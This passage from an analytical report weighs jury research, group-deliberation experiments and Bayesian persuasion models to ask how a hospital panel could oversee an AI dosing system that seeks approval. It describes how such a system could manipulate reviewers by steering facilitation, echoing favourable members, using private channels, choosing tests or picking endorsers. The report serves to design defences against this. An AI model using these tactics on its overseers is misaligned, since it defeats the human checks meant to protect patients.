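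Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the figure was the same for the shared and the private facilitator. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.15 to 6.3. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore come from the facilitator turning correct two-to-one majorities into unanimous votes, which would make no difference to a panel that decides by majority.

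Private facilitation did not make groups more accurate. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the shared facilitator higher, and one disliked that the private version "had different responses for every group member". The hospital therefore has little reason to open private channels to improve facilitation.

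AI facilitation improved the discussion but not the decision in an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues. The 281 groups worked without help, with a written reminder to share information, with a human facilitator, or with GPT-4o as facilitator. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. However, only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, the best option, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

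If the groups with GPT-4o had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, so at least half of their failures happened after they had mentioned enough to get the answer right. Facts about Myloria, which had looked best at the start, were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron were.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
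|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Three | Five |
| What members' own facts favoured | A different candidate for each member | The same wrong city for every member |
| How to find the best option | Count the "exceptional" ratings | Weigh good facts against bad ones |
| AI facilitator | GPT-5, when it judged a message useful | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds and when asked |
| What counted as correct | All members chose the best option | A majority chose the best option |
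| Correct without facilitation | 32.6% | 31% |
| Correct with AI facilitation | 56.5% | 23% |

Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, including the newer model and its better timing. For a review panel, members' initial beliefs probably matter most. Five people who have read the same misleading safety analysis will all lean towards the same wrong answer, as the groups choosing a city did. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier in this respect. The less encouraging result is therefore probably the better guide for the hospital, although a current model might do better than GPT-4o.

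In both experiments, the facilitator's only information about the options was what members wrote in the chat. It was not told which candidate was best, so any improvement had to come from the members' own information, and the facilitator could not have deliberately steered a group away from the best candidate.

The dosing system would be in the opposite position, because it has read all the logs and its goal is to be approved. As facilitator, it could summarise the pharmacist's praise at length, prompt whichever member sounded favourable and let the nurse stay silent, without writing anything false. A hospital that wants an AI facilitator should use a separate system, ideally from another company, that has not seen the safety analysis and gains nothing from approval. That system would still need monitoring, because the facilitators in the charity study apparently shifted money without any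 motive to do so. No facilitator can draw out a fact that none of the five members knows, such as what happened to patients left out of the analysis.

### Whether groups detect lies better

Members who share everything they know may still believe a sender that lies to them. The best-known evidence that groups are harder to deceive comes from four experiments that the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley published in 2015. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* reports that participants in the first two experiments watched ten videos of people making statements and judged, alone or in groups of three, whether each statement was true. Those in the third watched contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls*, who could win large sums by lying. The groups were consistently better than individuals at recognising lies, but no better at recognising truths. Klein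 and Epley concluded that the advantage came from discussion rather than from pooling separate opinions.

No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments, and the related evidence is mixed. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same pattern and another in which established groups did better than individuals. They also cite two studies that found no advantage for groups. One tested pairs, and the other tested groups of three to six but used only two speakers.

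In their own experiment, 250 people judged whether 16 written holiday stories were true. Most then saw the verdicts and reasons of one, five, nine or 13 earlier participants and could change their answers. Accuracy across the whole experiment rose from 64.6% to 66.6%, and seeing more verdicts did not help significantly more than seeing one. A control group, which saw a neutral summary of each story instead, improved less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), so part of the small gain may come from taking a second look. If Klein and Epley are right about discussion, participants may have gained so little because they could read others' reasons but not ask questions.

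The same problem affects a study more closely related to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles and asked them which paragraph a machine had written. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Members of ordinary groups of two or three scored 45.8% alone and 54.8% after discussion. Members of groups with a chatbot that asked probing questions without giving answers improved from 48.9% to 57.4%, a similar gain.

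Everyone judged the articles alone and then judged the same articles in a group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The machine-written paragraphs also came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models. Recognising a machine's style is a different task from recognising a false claim, and the hospital's panel members already know that an AI wrote the safety analysis.

### A participant with a hidden goal

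In *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (2023), Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues put liars inside the group, whereas the liar in the lie-detection studies was outside it. They ran 22 mock hiring panels of four or five students on video calls. All members read the candidates' résumés, and each also received private notes on one candidate's interview. Two members of each panel were secretly "spies", who would earn a bonus if the panel hired one of the two worst candidates. The spies held the notes on those candidates and could lie about them.

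The spies won in half of the panels. Afterwards, honest members rated the spies as slightly less trustworthy than they rated one another (3.67 against 3.92 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not significant in the panels that the spies had won. Software that analysed the participants' language classified at most 63.6% of them correctly, compared with about 60% if it had simply labelled everyone honest.

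Dunbar and colleagues suggest that successful spies let others speak first and then echoed them. In four of the ten spy-won panels they analysed for this, an honest member was the first to favour the weak candidate whom the panel later chose. The evidence for this strategy is thin, however. In the same study, spies initiated 34% of the changes of direction in the panels they won and 39% in the others. Still, if an AI system waited for a doctor to say something favourable and then repeated it, it would be hard to show that the system had persuaded anyone.

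These spies had an easier task than a single AI system would, because in a panel of five they already had two votes and needed only one more. But like the dosing system, they also had the advantage of evidence that nobody else could check. If a second member had seen each set of interview notes, the spies could not have lied about them so easily. This is another reason for the hospital to give at least one member direct access to the logs.

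No published experiment appears to have compared how well individuals and panels resist the same AI system with a hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) both gave an AI system a hidden incentive, but people talked to it one at a time. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), an AI agent joined discussions between two people who did not know it had its own preference. That study examined how an agent's prominence on the screen affects the discussion, not whether two people resist it better than one.

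In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using advice from an AI with no hidden goal. Groups made fairer decisions by one measure, and were also more willing to credit the AI when their decisions were correct. In a review panel, that willingness could add to the advantage a deceptive system already has from a good track record.

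The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give the same safety file to individuals, to panels that question an AI system together, and to panels whose members question it privately. They would instruct the AI to win approval whether or not the file described a safe system. They would need to count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

A rough calculation, not yet tested by experiment, suggests that voting alone might add little. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people answered 44.9% of questions wrongly when Claude argued for the wrong answer. If five such people voted independently and all questions were equally hard, the majority would still be wrong about 41% of the time.

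Real members would probably do worse than that if they only compared opinions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. Teams may not have been assigned at random, so seeing each other's forecasts might not have caused the extra shared errors. If it did, training all five members in the same way is less risky than letting them see one another's verdicts early.

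## Juries

Courts have long asked ordinary people to reach a decision after listening to skilled advocates who want a particular verdict. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, going back to the 1950s. Of these, 136 used mock juries, in which volunteers decide a simulated case. Mock juries allow controlled experiments, but their verdicts have no real consequences. Real juries are harder to study, because courts rarely let researchers into the jury room and researchers seldom know whether the defendant was guilty.

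In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court said that a jury protects the accused from an overzealous prosecutor and a biased judge. The Court said a jury should be large enough to deliberate, to withstand outside intimidation and to have a fair chance of representing the community. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, argue that the Court misjudged how many jurors this takes.

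### How a trial protects its jury

Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors. The judge dismisses people who could not be impartial, such as a friend of the defendant, and each side can usually reject a few more without giving a reason. As Smith and Saks note, neither side may reject people because of their race or sex. Since both sides can reject jurors, neither can shape the jury alone.

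Few personal characteristics predict how a juror will vote, so lawyers have little information to guide their choices. Removing everyone with a particular attitude can matter more. In most capital trials, courts exclude people who are unwilling to impose the death penalty. Devine and colleagues describe one mock-jury experiment in which juries without such people had a 19% higher conviction rate, and another in which those juries remembered the evidence less well than mixed juries did. A hospital that dismissed every sceptic of AI as biased might get a similar result. If the company that sells the dosing system can object to a sceptical nurse, someone with the opposite interest should be able to object to an enthusiastic pharmacist.

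During the trial, jurors may not discuss the case with lawyers, witnesses or anyone else outside the jury, and they may not investigate it themselves. Each side has to make its arguments in the courtroom, where the other side can hear them and reply. This is a reason for the hospital to close the private chats and have panel members question the system in front of one another. But the hospital shouldn't copy the ban on investigating, because members need the logs to find out what the safety analysis leaves out.

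A judge can also keep evidence from the jury, for instance because it would prejudice jurors more than inform them. This works best before the jurors have heard it. If they already have, the judge tells them to disregard it. Devine and colleagues found that such instructions generally fail and sometimes have the opposite effect. In one mock-jury experiment, the conviction rate was 31% among juries that had seen emotional news coverage of the case and 11% among juries that had not. Telling jurors to ignore the coverage did not reduce the bias.

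Deliberation does not reliably reduce bias either. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of juror bias, describes a mock murder trial in which deliberation reduced the effect of hostile publicity. In an experiment that Devine and colleagues review, deliberation removed the bias when the prosecution's case was weak but increased it when the case was moderately strong. If the dosing system's analysis mentions the patient whom the nurse once lost, the chair cannot undo the effect by asking the nurse to forget it. Someone without a vote would have to screen the system's submissions before the panel sees them, and keep a list of what they removed in case any of it was important.

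A jury's most important protection is probably hearing from both sides. Smith and Saks point to defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Some of the studies that Devine and colleagues review found expert witnesses more influential when nobody cross-examined them or called an opposing expert. But another found that a neutral, court-appointed expert had no more influence than one testifying under adversarial conditions.

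Overall, experts had surprisingly little effect on verdicts. In one study, an expert's sophisticated computer animation of a car accident had no effect on mock juries' decisions about fault or damages. In interviews, jurors from capital cases often dismissed professional experts as "hired guns".

These jurors seem to have resisted experts much better than the participants in the chat experiments resisted AI systems. Perhaps the jurors were more sceptical because they knew that one side was paying the expert. The AI systems also talked one-on-one with participants for 14 minutes and answered each doubt as it came up, which an expert witness can't do with a juror.

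The hospital could appoint someone to argue against approval, preferably a person who doubts the system rather than a supporter playing the sceptic. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* (Cohen and Berryessa, 2026) cites earlier research in which genuine dissent led groups to consider more alternatives than an assigned devil's advocate did. The doubter would also need time and access to the logs, because otherwise both sides would be arguing from a record that only one of them had written.

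Finally, the judge controls the process but not the verdict. In the 1950s, the lawyer Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that had gone to a jury. *The Hung Jury* puts the total at 3,576 trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial replication with over 300 trials, found a similar pattern. About one verdict in five would have been different without a jury, so the jury is a real check on the judge. The 78% agreement is weaker evidence that juries are accurate, because judge and jury heard the same witnesses and a convincing liar could have fooled both.

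A judge still has considerable influence through control of the process. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock juries were twice as likely to convict a defendant in a trial that joined several cases as in a separate trial. Similarly, the hospital's panel might approve the system for insulin, painkillers and blood thinners in a single vote, even though it would have refused one of them in separate votes. The sender should not decide how to divide the question.

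### Majorities and lone dissenters

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had first voted. The verdict favoured by the majority on the first ballot became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded from this that deliberation was not a significant part of jury decisions, according to *A Jury of One*, a study by Nicole Waters and Valerie Hans.

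Evidence that convinces eight jurors before discussion will probably convince some of the other four once they talk about it, so the 90% figure does not show that majorities bully minorities into agreeing. In one experiment reviewed by Devine and colleagues, researchers separated the effect of arguments from the effect of numbers by forming juries with a two-thirds majority and having two members of the majority argue for the opposite verdict. Whether jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not on how many people had initially favoured it.

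If that is right, a sender can strengthen a majority without speaking to any of its members. For example, a safety analysis with 40 arguments for approval and three against gives the members who favour approval much more to say.

Large majorities also lose sometimes. *Hung Juries*, which introduces a report from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), says that juries acquitted in more than 12% of trials in which a large majority first voted to convict.

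Majorities for acquittal are harder to overturn than majorities for conviction. In 1988, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined 12 studies and found that juries convicted 67% of the time when two thirds of the jurors initially favoured conviction, but acquitted 94% of the time when two thirds initially favoured acquittal. This is probably because jurors may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, so a juror who argues for acquittal needs only to raise a doubt.

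Devine and colleagues extended this work by pooling more studies. The table gives their results for about 1,500 six-person juries that began divided, most of them mock juries.

| First preferences (guilty–not guilty) | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4–2 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3–3 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 2–4 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
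| 1–5 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |

A single juror who favoured acquittal prevented a conviction in 17% of these juries, while two such jurors did so in 55%. In the hospital, if only the statistician doubts the safety analysis, the panel will probably approve the system. The statistician would be much more likely to prevent approval if the nurse also had doubts.

Part of this difference comes from the majority having four members instead of five. The Supreme Court assumed in 1970 that only the proportion mattered, so that two dissenters among 12 jurors would be no better off than one among six. Smith and Saks show that the studies cited by the Court had found the opposite. In one of them, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave answers they could see were wrong if everyone else in the group gave them. A unanimous majority of three people influenced them far more than a majority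 of eight with one dissenter.

The figures that Devine and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Juries that started at ten to two failed to convict in 35% of cases, compared with 17% for those that started at five to one. The first group had only 17 juries, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

The pull towards acquittal may also be weaker in real trials. In two field studies, 50% and 71% of real juries that were evenly split on the first ballot went on to convict, far more than in the laboratory. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, reanalysed three field studies after correcting what they considered a bias in how the original researchers had coded the votes. They still found a pull towards acquittal, but a weaker one than in mock juries.

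The hospital's patients would have no comparable protection unless the panel had a demanding standard of proof. If members are asked only whether the system seems safe, a dissenter has to prove that it is dangerous, whereas if they must refuse unless the evidence shows that it is safe, the dissenter only has to point out gaps in the evidence. The standard needs careful wording, because Devine and colleagues found that different definitions of reasonable doubt substantially changed mock juries' verdicts.

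### Size and unanimity

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies that compared juries of six and 12, with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors in total. Larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated for longer and possibly remembered testimony more accurately. They also failed to reach a verdict more often. (Devine and colleagues' summary of the same study has this last result the wrong way round.)

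Larger juries represent minorities better mostly because of arithmetic. If 10% of a population belongs to a minority, 72% of randomly chosen juries of 12 will include at least one member of it, compared with 47% of juries of six. By the same calculation, a panel of five has a 41% chance of including someone who holds a view held by one in ten qualified people. The chance of including at least two, so that each has an ally, is only about 8%. A hospital that wants such a view on its panel should choose people who hold it, because random selection would leave it out of most panels of five.

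Including people from different backgrounds can also change how the other members behave. *What do other people think he deserves?* summarises an experiment with six-person mock juries, some all white and some with two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for longer, discussed more facts and made fewer false statements, largely because the white jurors behaved differently. Juries of six have some advantages over juries of 12, however. Devine and colleagues report that members of smaller juries took part more, and more equally.

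Most juries that must be unanimous reach a verdict. NCSC's *A Profile of Hung Juries* gives an average hung-jury rate of 6.2% across 30 American sites. A common argument for unanimity is that a majority that cannot outvote the minority has to answer its objections. The evidence gives this some support. In the experiment reported in *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, and in several others, juries that did not have to be unanimous reached verdicts sooner. In the studies that Devine and colleagues review, such juries also tended to stop talking once they had enough votes, while members of juries that did have to be unanimous tended to be more confident in their verdicts. Confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, and effects on the verdicts themselves were small and probably confined to close cases.

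Hastie, Penrod and Pennington also distinguished two styles of discussion. In 28% of their juries, members voted at once and organised the discussion around the verdicts. In 35%, they went through the evidence before voting, and the rest mixed the two styles. The hospital's panel has good reason to start with the evidence. If the members begin by saying whether they favour approval, the nurse may never mention the doubled doses after a change of shift, because nobody has asked about night shifts.

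Jurors may vote for a verdict they disagree with, even when unanimity is required. Waters and Hans surveyed nearly 3,500 people who had served on real juries, and over a third said they would have reached a different verdict from their jury if the decision had been theirs alone. The hospital could therefore get five votes for approval even if one or two members still thought the system was unsafe. Models of strategic voting are another reason to be cautious about unanimity.

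Courts can also combine unanimity and majority rules. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* describes the practice in six Australian jurisdictions, where jurors must first try to agree unanimously on certain offences. If they still disagree after a set time, the judge tells them that a vote of 11 to one or ten to two is enough, depending on the jurisdiction. This ensures that jurors hear the minority out, at least for a while, without letting one stubborn person block a verdict indefinitely.

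Whatever the rule, the hospital has to decide what happens if the panel can't agree. If the system still needs a doctor's approval for each dose, a deadlock can leave that requirement in place. But if the system is already acting alone and the panel is deciding whether to stop it, letting it continue by default would reward a sender for merely keeping the members divided.

### When discussion makes a group more extreme

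In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with over 500 mock juries, made up of more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors first judged cases individually and then discussed them. When juries set a sum of money as punishment, they systematically chose more than their median member had chosen before the discussion. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher sum were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

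Discussion raised ratings of how severely to punish when they were already high and lowered them when they were already low. This is known as *group polarisation*, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured. If all five members of the hospital's panel mildly favour approval after reading the safety analysis, discussion could make them strongly favour it, even without new evidence. The system could then get firm approval by persuading each member only a little.

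Discussion can also introduce a bias that individual judgements lacked. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, found that a defendant's looks affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation* reports an experiment in which jurors came to remember false details from the discussion as part of the trial, especially details favouring the prosecution when several jurors agreed on them. The false memories did not change the verdicts. A panel that can consult its record during the discussion could at least check what the analysis said.

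One experiment with six-person juries found a way to make a minority harder to overrule. Each jury began divided four to two. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they formed a majority. These juries never chose the death penalty and usually failed to agree, while juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose it. The hospital could let members with similar doubts meet before the full panel does, although this may lead to more deadlocks. Meeting first in small groups would also help a sender that managed to bring two persuaded members together.

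### Writing down a judgement before the discussion

The simplest remedy is for each member to write down a judgement privately before the discussion starts. The best evidence for this step comes from real jurors, whose final votes can hide an earlier disagreement. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* examined drug cases with minority defendants in Washington, D.C. On the first ballot, Black jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote for conviction, but this difference had disappeared by the final ballot.

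Cohen and Berryessa's small pilot study shows the same loss. Six of its participants privately chose "not guilty" before the discussion, and all six voted "guilty" afterwards. Cohen and Berryessa point out that the change of vote cannot show whether they heard good arguments or merely gave in. Panel members should therefore write down their reasons as well as their verdicts. If the statistician first writes "no, because 40 patients are missing from the second table" and later votes yes, the hospital can check whether anyone found the 40 patients.

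Members should write these judgements after seeing the evidence from both sides, if there are two. The American Psychological Association describes experiments by Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo with students and prospective jurors, who interpreted new evidence in favour of whichever side they already leaned towards. Asking the pharmacist for a verdict halfway through the hearing could strengthen such a leaning. Letting members talk during the hearing is also risky. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises research by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung, who found that jurors who discussed the evidence before formal deliberation could systematically bias the verdicts.

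Members should also keep their first judgements sealed while they go through the evidence, since an early count would show everyone which side was winning. They can then reveal their judgements together, which avoids the effects of voting one after another. Members can still change their minds, and often should. These studies show that discussion can erase evidence of disagreement, but they don't show that writing the disagreement down first leads juries to more accurate verdicts. Researchers would need cases with a known right answer to test that.

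Sealed judgements would show a hospital whether the members behind a unanimous vote had agreed independently. Five members who wrote "yes" on their own, for different reasons, provide much stronger support than three who wrote "no" and changed their minds in the last ten minutes.

### Where the comparison fails

The most serious of the hospital panel's disadvantages compared with a jury is that the sender has no opponent. A prosecutor who leaves out an inconvenient witness has to expect the defence to call them. If the dosing system leaves out the patients with kidney failure, nobody has the job of finding them. Most jury researchers take this opposition for granted, so their findings on size and unanimity may be too optimistic for a panel that hears only one side.

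The amount of contact also differs. Devine and colleagues report that when courts let jurors ask questions, juries usually asked three or fewer. A panel could ask an AI system hundreds, and each answer would give the system another chance to persuade.

A typical jury also hears one case and then disbands, while the hospital's panel might review the same system every few months. Some people serve on more than one jury, and the evidence on how this affects them is mixed. Devine and colleagues conclude that experienced jurors are somewhat more inclined to convict and have more influence over other jurors. They also seem to compare each case with earlier ones. In 40 close trials, juries convicted less often if they included people who had seen a particularly strong prosecution in an earlier case. Similarly, a panel that had just reviewed three terrible dosing systems might find a mediocre one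 impressive.

A jury's next case will probably have different lawyers, who know little about how the jurors think, whereas the dosing system could keep a transcript of every hearing.

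## Voting rules when an interested party supplies the evidence

The number of members a sender has to win over matters more the better the sender knows them individually. Economists have studied this mostly with mathematical models, but simple arithmetic that ignores the sender's strategy is a useful start.

Suppose the dosing system is unsafe and has a 30% chance of persuading each of the five members to approve it, independently of the others. A majority would then approve it 16.3% of the time, and all five would approve it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so requiring unanimity looks almost 70 times safer than requiring a majority.

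Most of that advantage disappears if the members share a cause of error. Suppose that half the time all five make the same judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading table, and that this judgement still has a 30% chance of being wrong. The rest of the time they err independently. A majority now approves the unsafe system 23.2% of the time, and all five approve it 15.1% of the time. The shared mistakes account for 15 percentage points under either rule, so stricter voting cannot remove them.

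Requiring unanimity also blocks good proposals. If each of five members independently has a 90% chance of approving a safe system, a majority will approve it 99.1% of the time, but all five will approve it only 59.0% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe system approved, independent errors | Unsafe system approved, errors shared half the time | Safe system approved, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
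| Three of five | 16.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 16.5% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.24% | 15.1% | 59.0% |

When the members share half their judgements on both safe and unsafe systems, requiring five approvals instead of four reduces wrongful approvals by only 1.4 percentage points and rightful ones by about 16. Based on these figures, the hospital should require four. But the calculation holds the 30% fixed, and a sender that needs five votes will probably prepare a different case from one that needs three.

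### When the sender designs the test

In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician who wants voters to approve a proposal can adapt the evidence by choosing how the proposal is tested. Everyone sees the result and understands how the test works, and the voters revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The politician can't lie about the result but can choose a test that is easy to pass.

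Suppose the members of the hospital panel all start out thinking that the dosing system has a 30% chance of being safe. The kidney specialist would approve it if that chance were at least 50%, the pharmacist at 55%, the nurse at 60%, the patients' representative at 70% and the statistician at 80%. The statistician is the *most demanding member*, and in effect treats approving an unsafe system as four times as bad as refusing a safe one.

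Suppose 300 of 1,000 such proposals are safe. The sender wants as many as possible to pass its test. It lets all 300 safe ones through, because each adds an approval and makes a pass more believable. It then lets unsafe ones through until the member whose vote it needs would only just approve. Under majority rule that member is the nurse, who accepts a pass if at least 60% of the passing proposals are safe. The sender can pass 500 (300 divided by 0.6), of which 200 are unsafe. Under unanimity it has to satisfy the statistician, who requires 80%, so it can pass only 375 (300 divided by 0.8), of which 75 are unsafe.

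The sender's best approval rate is therefore 0.3 divided by the decisive member's threshold. This rate is 50% under majority rule and 37.5% under unanimity. An unsafe system has a 28.6% chance of approval under majority rule (200 of 700 unsafe systems) and 10.7% under unanimity (75 of 700).

The hospital loses no safe proposals under unanimity here, unlike in the arithmetic above, because the sender responds to the stricter rule with a better test. This is possible only if a good enough test exists. If the best available test could raise the members' belief only to 0.75, the statistician would always refuse and the hospital would lose all 300 safe proposals.

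A more informative test benefits the lenient members too. The kidney specialist, who weighs a wrongful approval and a missed benefit equally, gets 300 good approvals and 200 bad ones under majority rule, but only 75 bad ones under unanimity. Alonso and Câmara prove that every voter likes unanimity at least as well as any weaker rule if the voters agree on which facts make approval more attractive and would agree on the right decision once they knew all the facts. If they would disagree even with full information, some may find unanimity too strict.

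A sender facing a majority rule can also exploit differences between the voters. In an example adapted from Alonso and Câmara, representatives of three hospital wards vote by majority on a system that will help one ward and harm the other two. Each ward is equally likely to benefit. Representatives count help to their own ward as +1.1 and harm as −1, so without further evidence all three vote no. If they knew which ward would benefit, the other two would still vote no. But the sender can choose a test that reveals only one of the two wards that would be harmed. The other two representatives then each face an even chance of +1.1 or −1, which is slightly favourable, so they vote yes and outvote the third. The system is always approved, and each ward loses 0.3 on average.

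The same tactic can work on people who want the same thing. Suppose all the members would refuse a harmful system, but the nurse mainly fears severe harm while the statistician counts all harm alike. A test result that leaves a moderate chance of mild harm may win the nurse's vote, and one that leaves a small chance of severe harm may win the statistician's. If a third member would accept either result, the sender can get a majority with the nurse in the first case and with the statistician in the second.

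Letting the sender choose an endorser can be as harmful as letting it choose the test. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who can pick any intermediary, and show that person the facts in private, does as well as with the best possible test. The best intermediary for the politician is less biased towards the proposal than the politician but more biased than the voters. The hospital should therefore pick any outside validator itself.

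### Private channels and decisive votes

So far all five members have seen the same evidence. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) models a sender who can give each member a different private message and coordinate the messages. This doesn't help the sender if approval must be unanimous. A member's vote matters only if everyone else approves, so each member reasons as if all the others had received favourable messages, and the chance of approving an unsafe system stays at 10.7%.

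Under any weaker rule, the sender can win approval almost every time, whether or not the system is safe, because members who care only about the outcome will consider only the cases in which their vote would change it. Under majority rule, the nurse's vote changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four members approve. The sender can arrange for such cases to be rare and to occur mostly when the system is safe.

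An invented example shows how this works:

| Members who receive a favourable message | Safe system (per 10,000 hearings) | Unsafe system (per 10,000 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 9,900 | 9,985 |
| Exactly three, chosen at random | 100 | 5 |
| Exactly two, chosen at random | 0 | 10 |

A nurse with a favourable message can change the outcome only if exactly three members, including the nurse, received one. That happens 20 times as often when the system is safe as when it is unsafe, so even a nurse who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance the system is safe concludes that in such a case the chance is about 90%. That is high enough for even the statistician to vote yes. A member with an unfavourable message can change the outcome only if exactly two others received favourable ones. This happens only when the system is unsafe, so that member votes no. If everyone reasons this way,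 the panel approves an unsafe system in 9,990 hearings out of 10,000. In almost all of them every member votes yes, so no member could have changed the result alone.

Few nurses would reason like this. A nurse who asked only whether the system was safe would notice that a favourable message is almost no evidence of safety, because it arrives almost every time, and would refuse. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) uses a model closer to this behaviour, in which voters care whether their own vote is right, not whether it is decisive.

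Private messages still help the sender against such voters. When the system is unsafe, the sender can give the kidney specialist a favourable message up to 42.9% of the time before the message stops being convincing. The limits for the other four voters are 35.1%, 28.6%, 18.4% and 10.7%. Under majority rule, each wrongful approval needs only three favourable messages, so the sender can vary which three voters it persuades and tell the other two the truth. The five limits add up to 135.6%, which, divided by three, allows wrongful approvals 45.2% of the time.

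| Approvals needed | Unsafe system approved: public test | Private messages, members vote on their own belief | Private messages, members consider only decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 28.6% | 45.2% | Nearly 100% |
| Four of five | 18.4% | 28.8% | Nearly 100% |
| All five | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The 45.2% scheme fails as soon as the members compare messages. A safe system always produces five favourable messages, so a single unfavourable one proves the system is unsafe. This is a strong reason to put every private answer into the record before the vote, especially if the hospital doesn't require unanimity.

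Leaving members to tell one another what they heard is less reliable. Bardhi and Guo point out that if members can talk before voting, they may pool their messages and vote on the combined evidence. But the model also allows an outcome in which everyone ignores the talk and follows their own message.

Bardhi and Guo also consider a sender that can only show each member evidence about that member's own area. The pharmacist might see only evidence about drug interactions, and the nurse only evidence about night shifts. With this restriction, the sender can no longer guarantee approval under the weaker rules, and every member does better than with private messages that draw on all the evidence. This supports giving members narrow briefs when a hospital can't close the private channels, although narrow briefs may also stop members from noticing how problems in different areas combine.

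Private persuasion is easier to plan than public persuasion, as well as more effective. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the sender's best set of private messages. They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, that no efficient method can come close to the best public message in every case. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, find that the public problem stays hard even if the sender accepts an approximate solution. This difficulty doesn't protect a small panel, because the results concern the worst cases among large problems. With five members choosing between safe and unsafe, the sender can do the calculation above by hand.

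### Members who rely on one another

In these models, reading takes no effort. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, assume that it does take effort, so it is sensible for some members to approve a proposal without reading the report. Members who already strongly favour the proposal, or are almost sure to reject it, have little reason to read the report, so only those in between will. The others may approve if a colleague they trust has read the report and liked it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

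A cascade can make an additional veto useful to the sender. Suppose a nurse thinks there is an 18% chance that the dosing system would benefit night staff and their patients, and considers the report worth reading only if that chance is at least 20%. If the nurse decides alone, the nurse rejects the system without reading the report. Suppose a pharmacist also has a veto, sees a 30% chance of benefit and is willing to read the report. If every system that would satisfy the nurse would also satisfy the pharmacist, the pharmacist's approval raises the nurse's estimate to 60% (18 divided by 30). The nurse weighs gains and losses equally, so this is enough for the nurse to approve without reading. The chance of approval therefore rises from zero to 30%.

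Bardhi and Guo reach the opposite conclusion, that extra members never help the sender under unanimity, because members in their model learn without effort. A hospital panel with two years of dosing logs to read is closer to Caillaud and Tirole's model, where learning takes effort. The nurse in this example gains on average from the cascade by relying on a colleague who has read the report.

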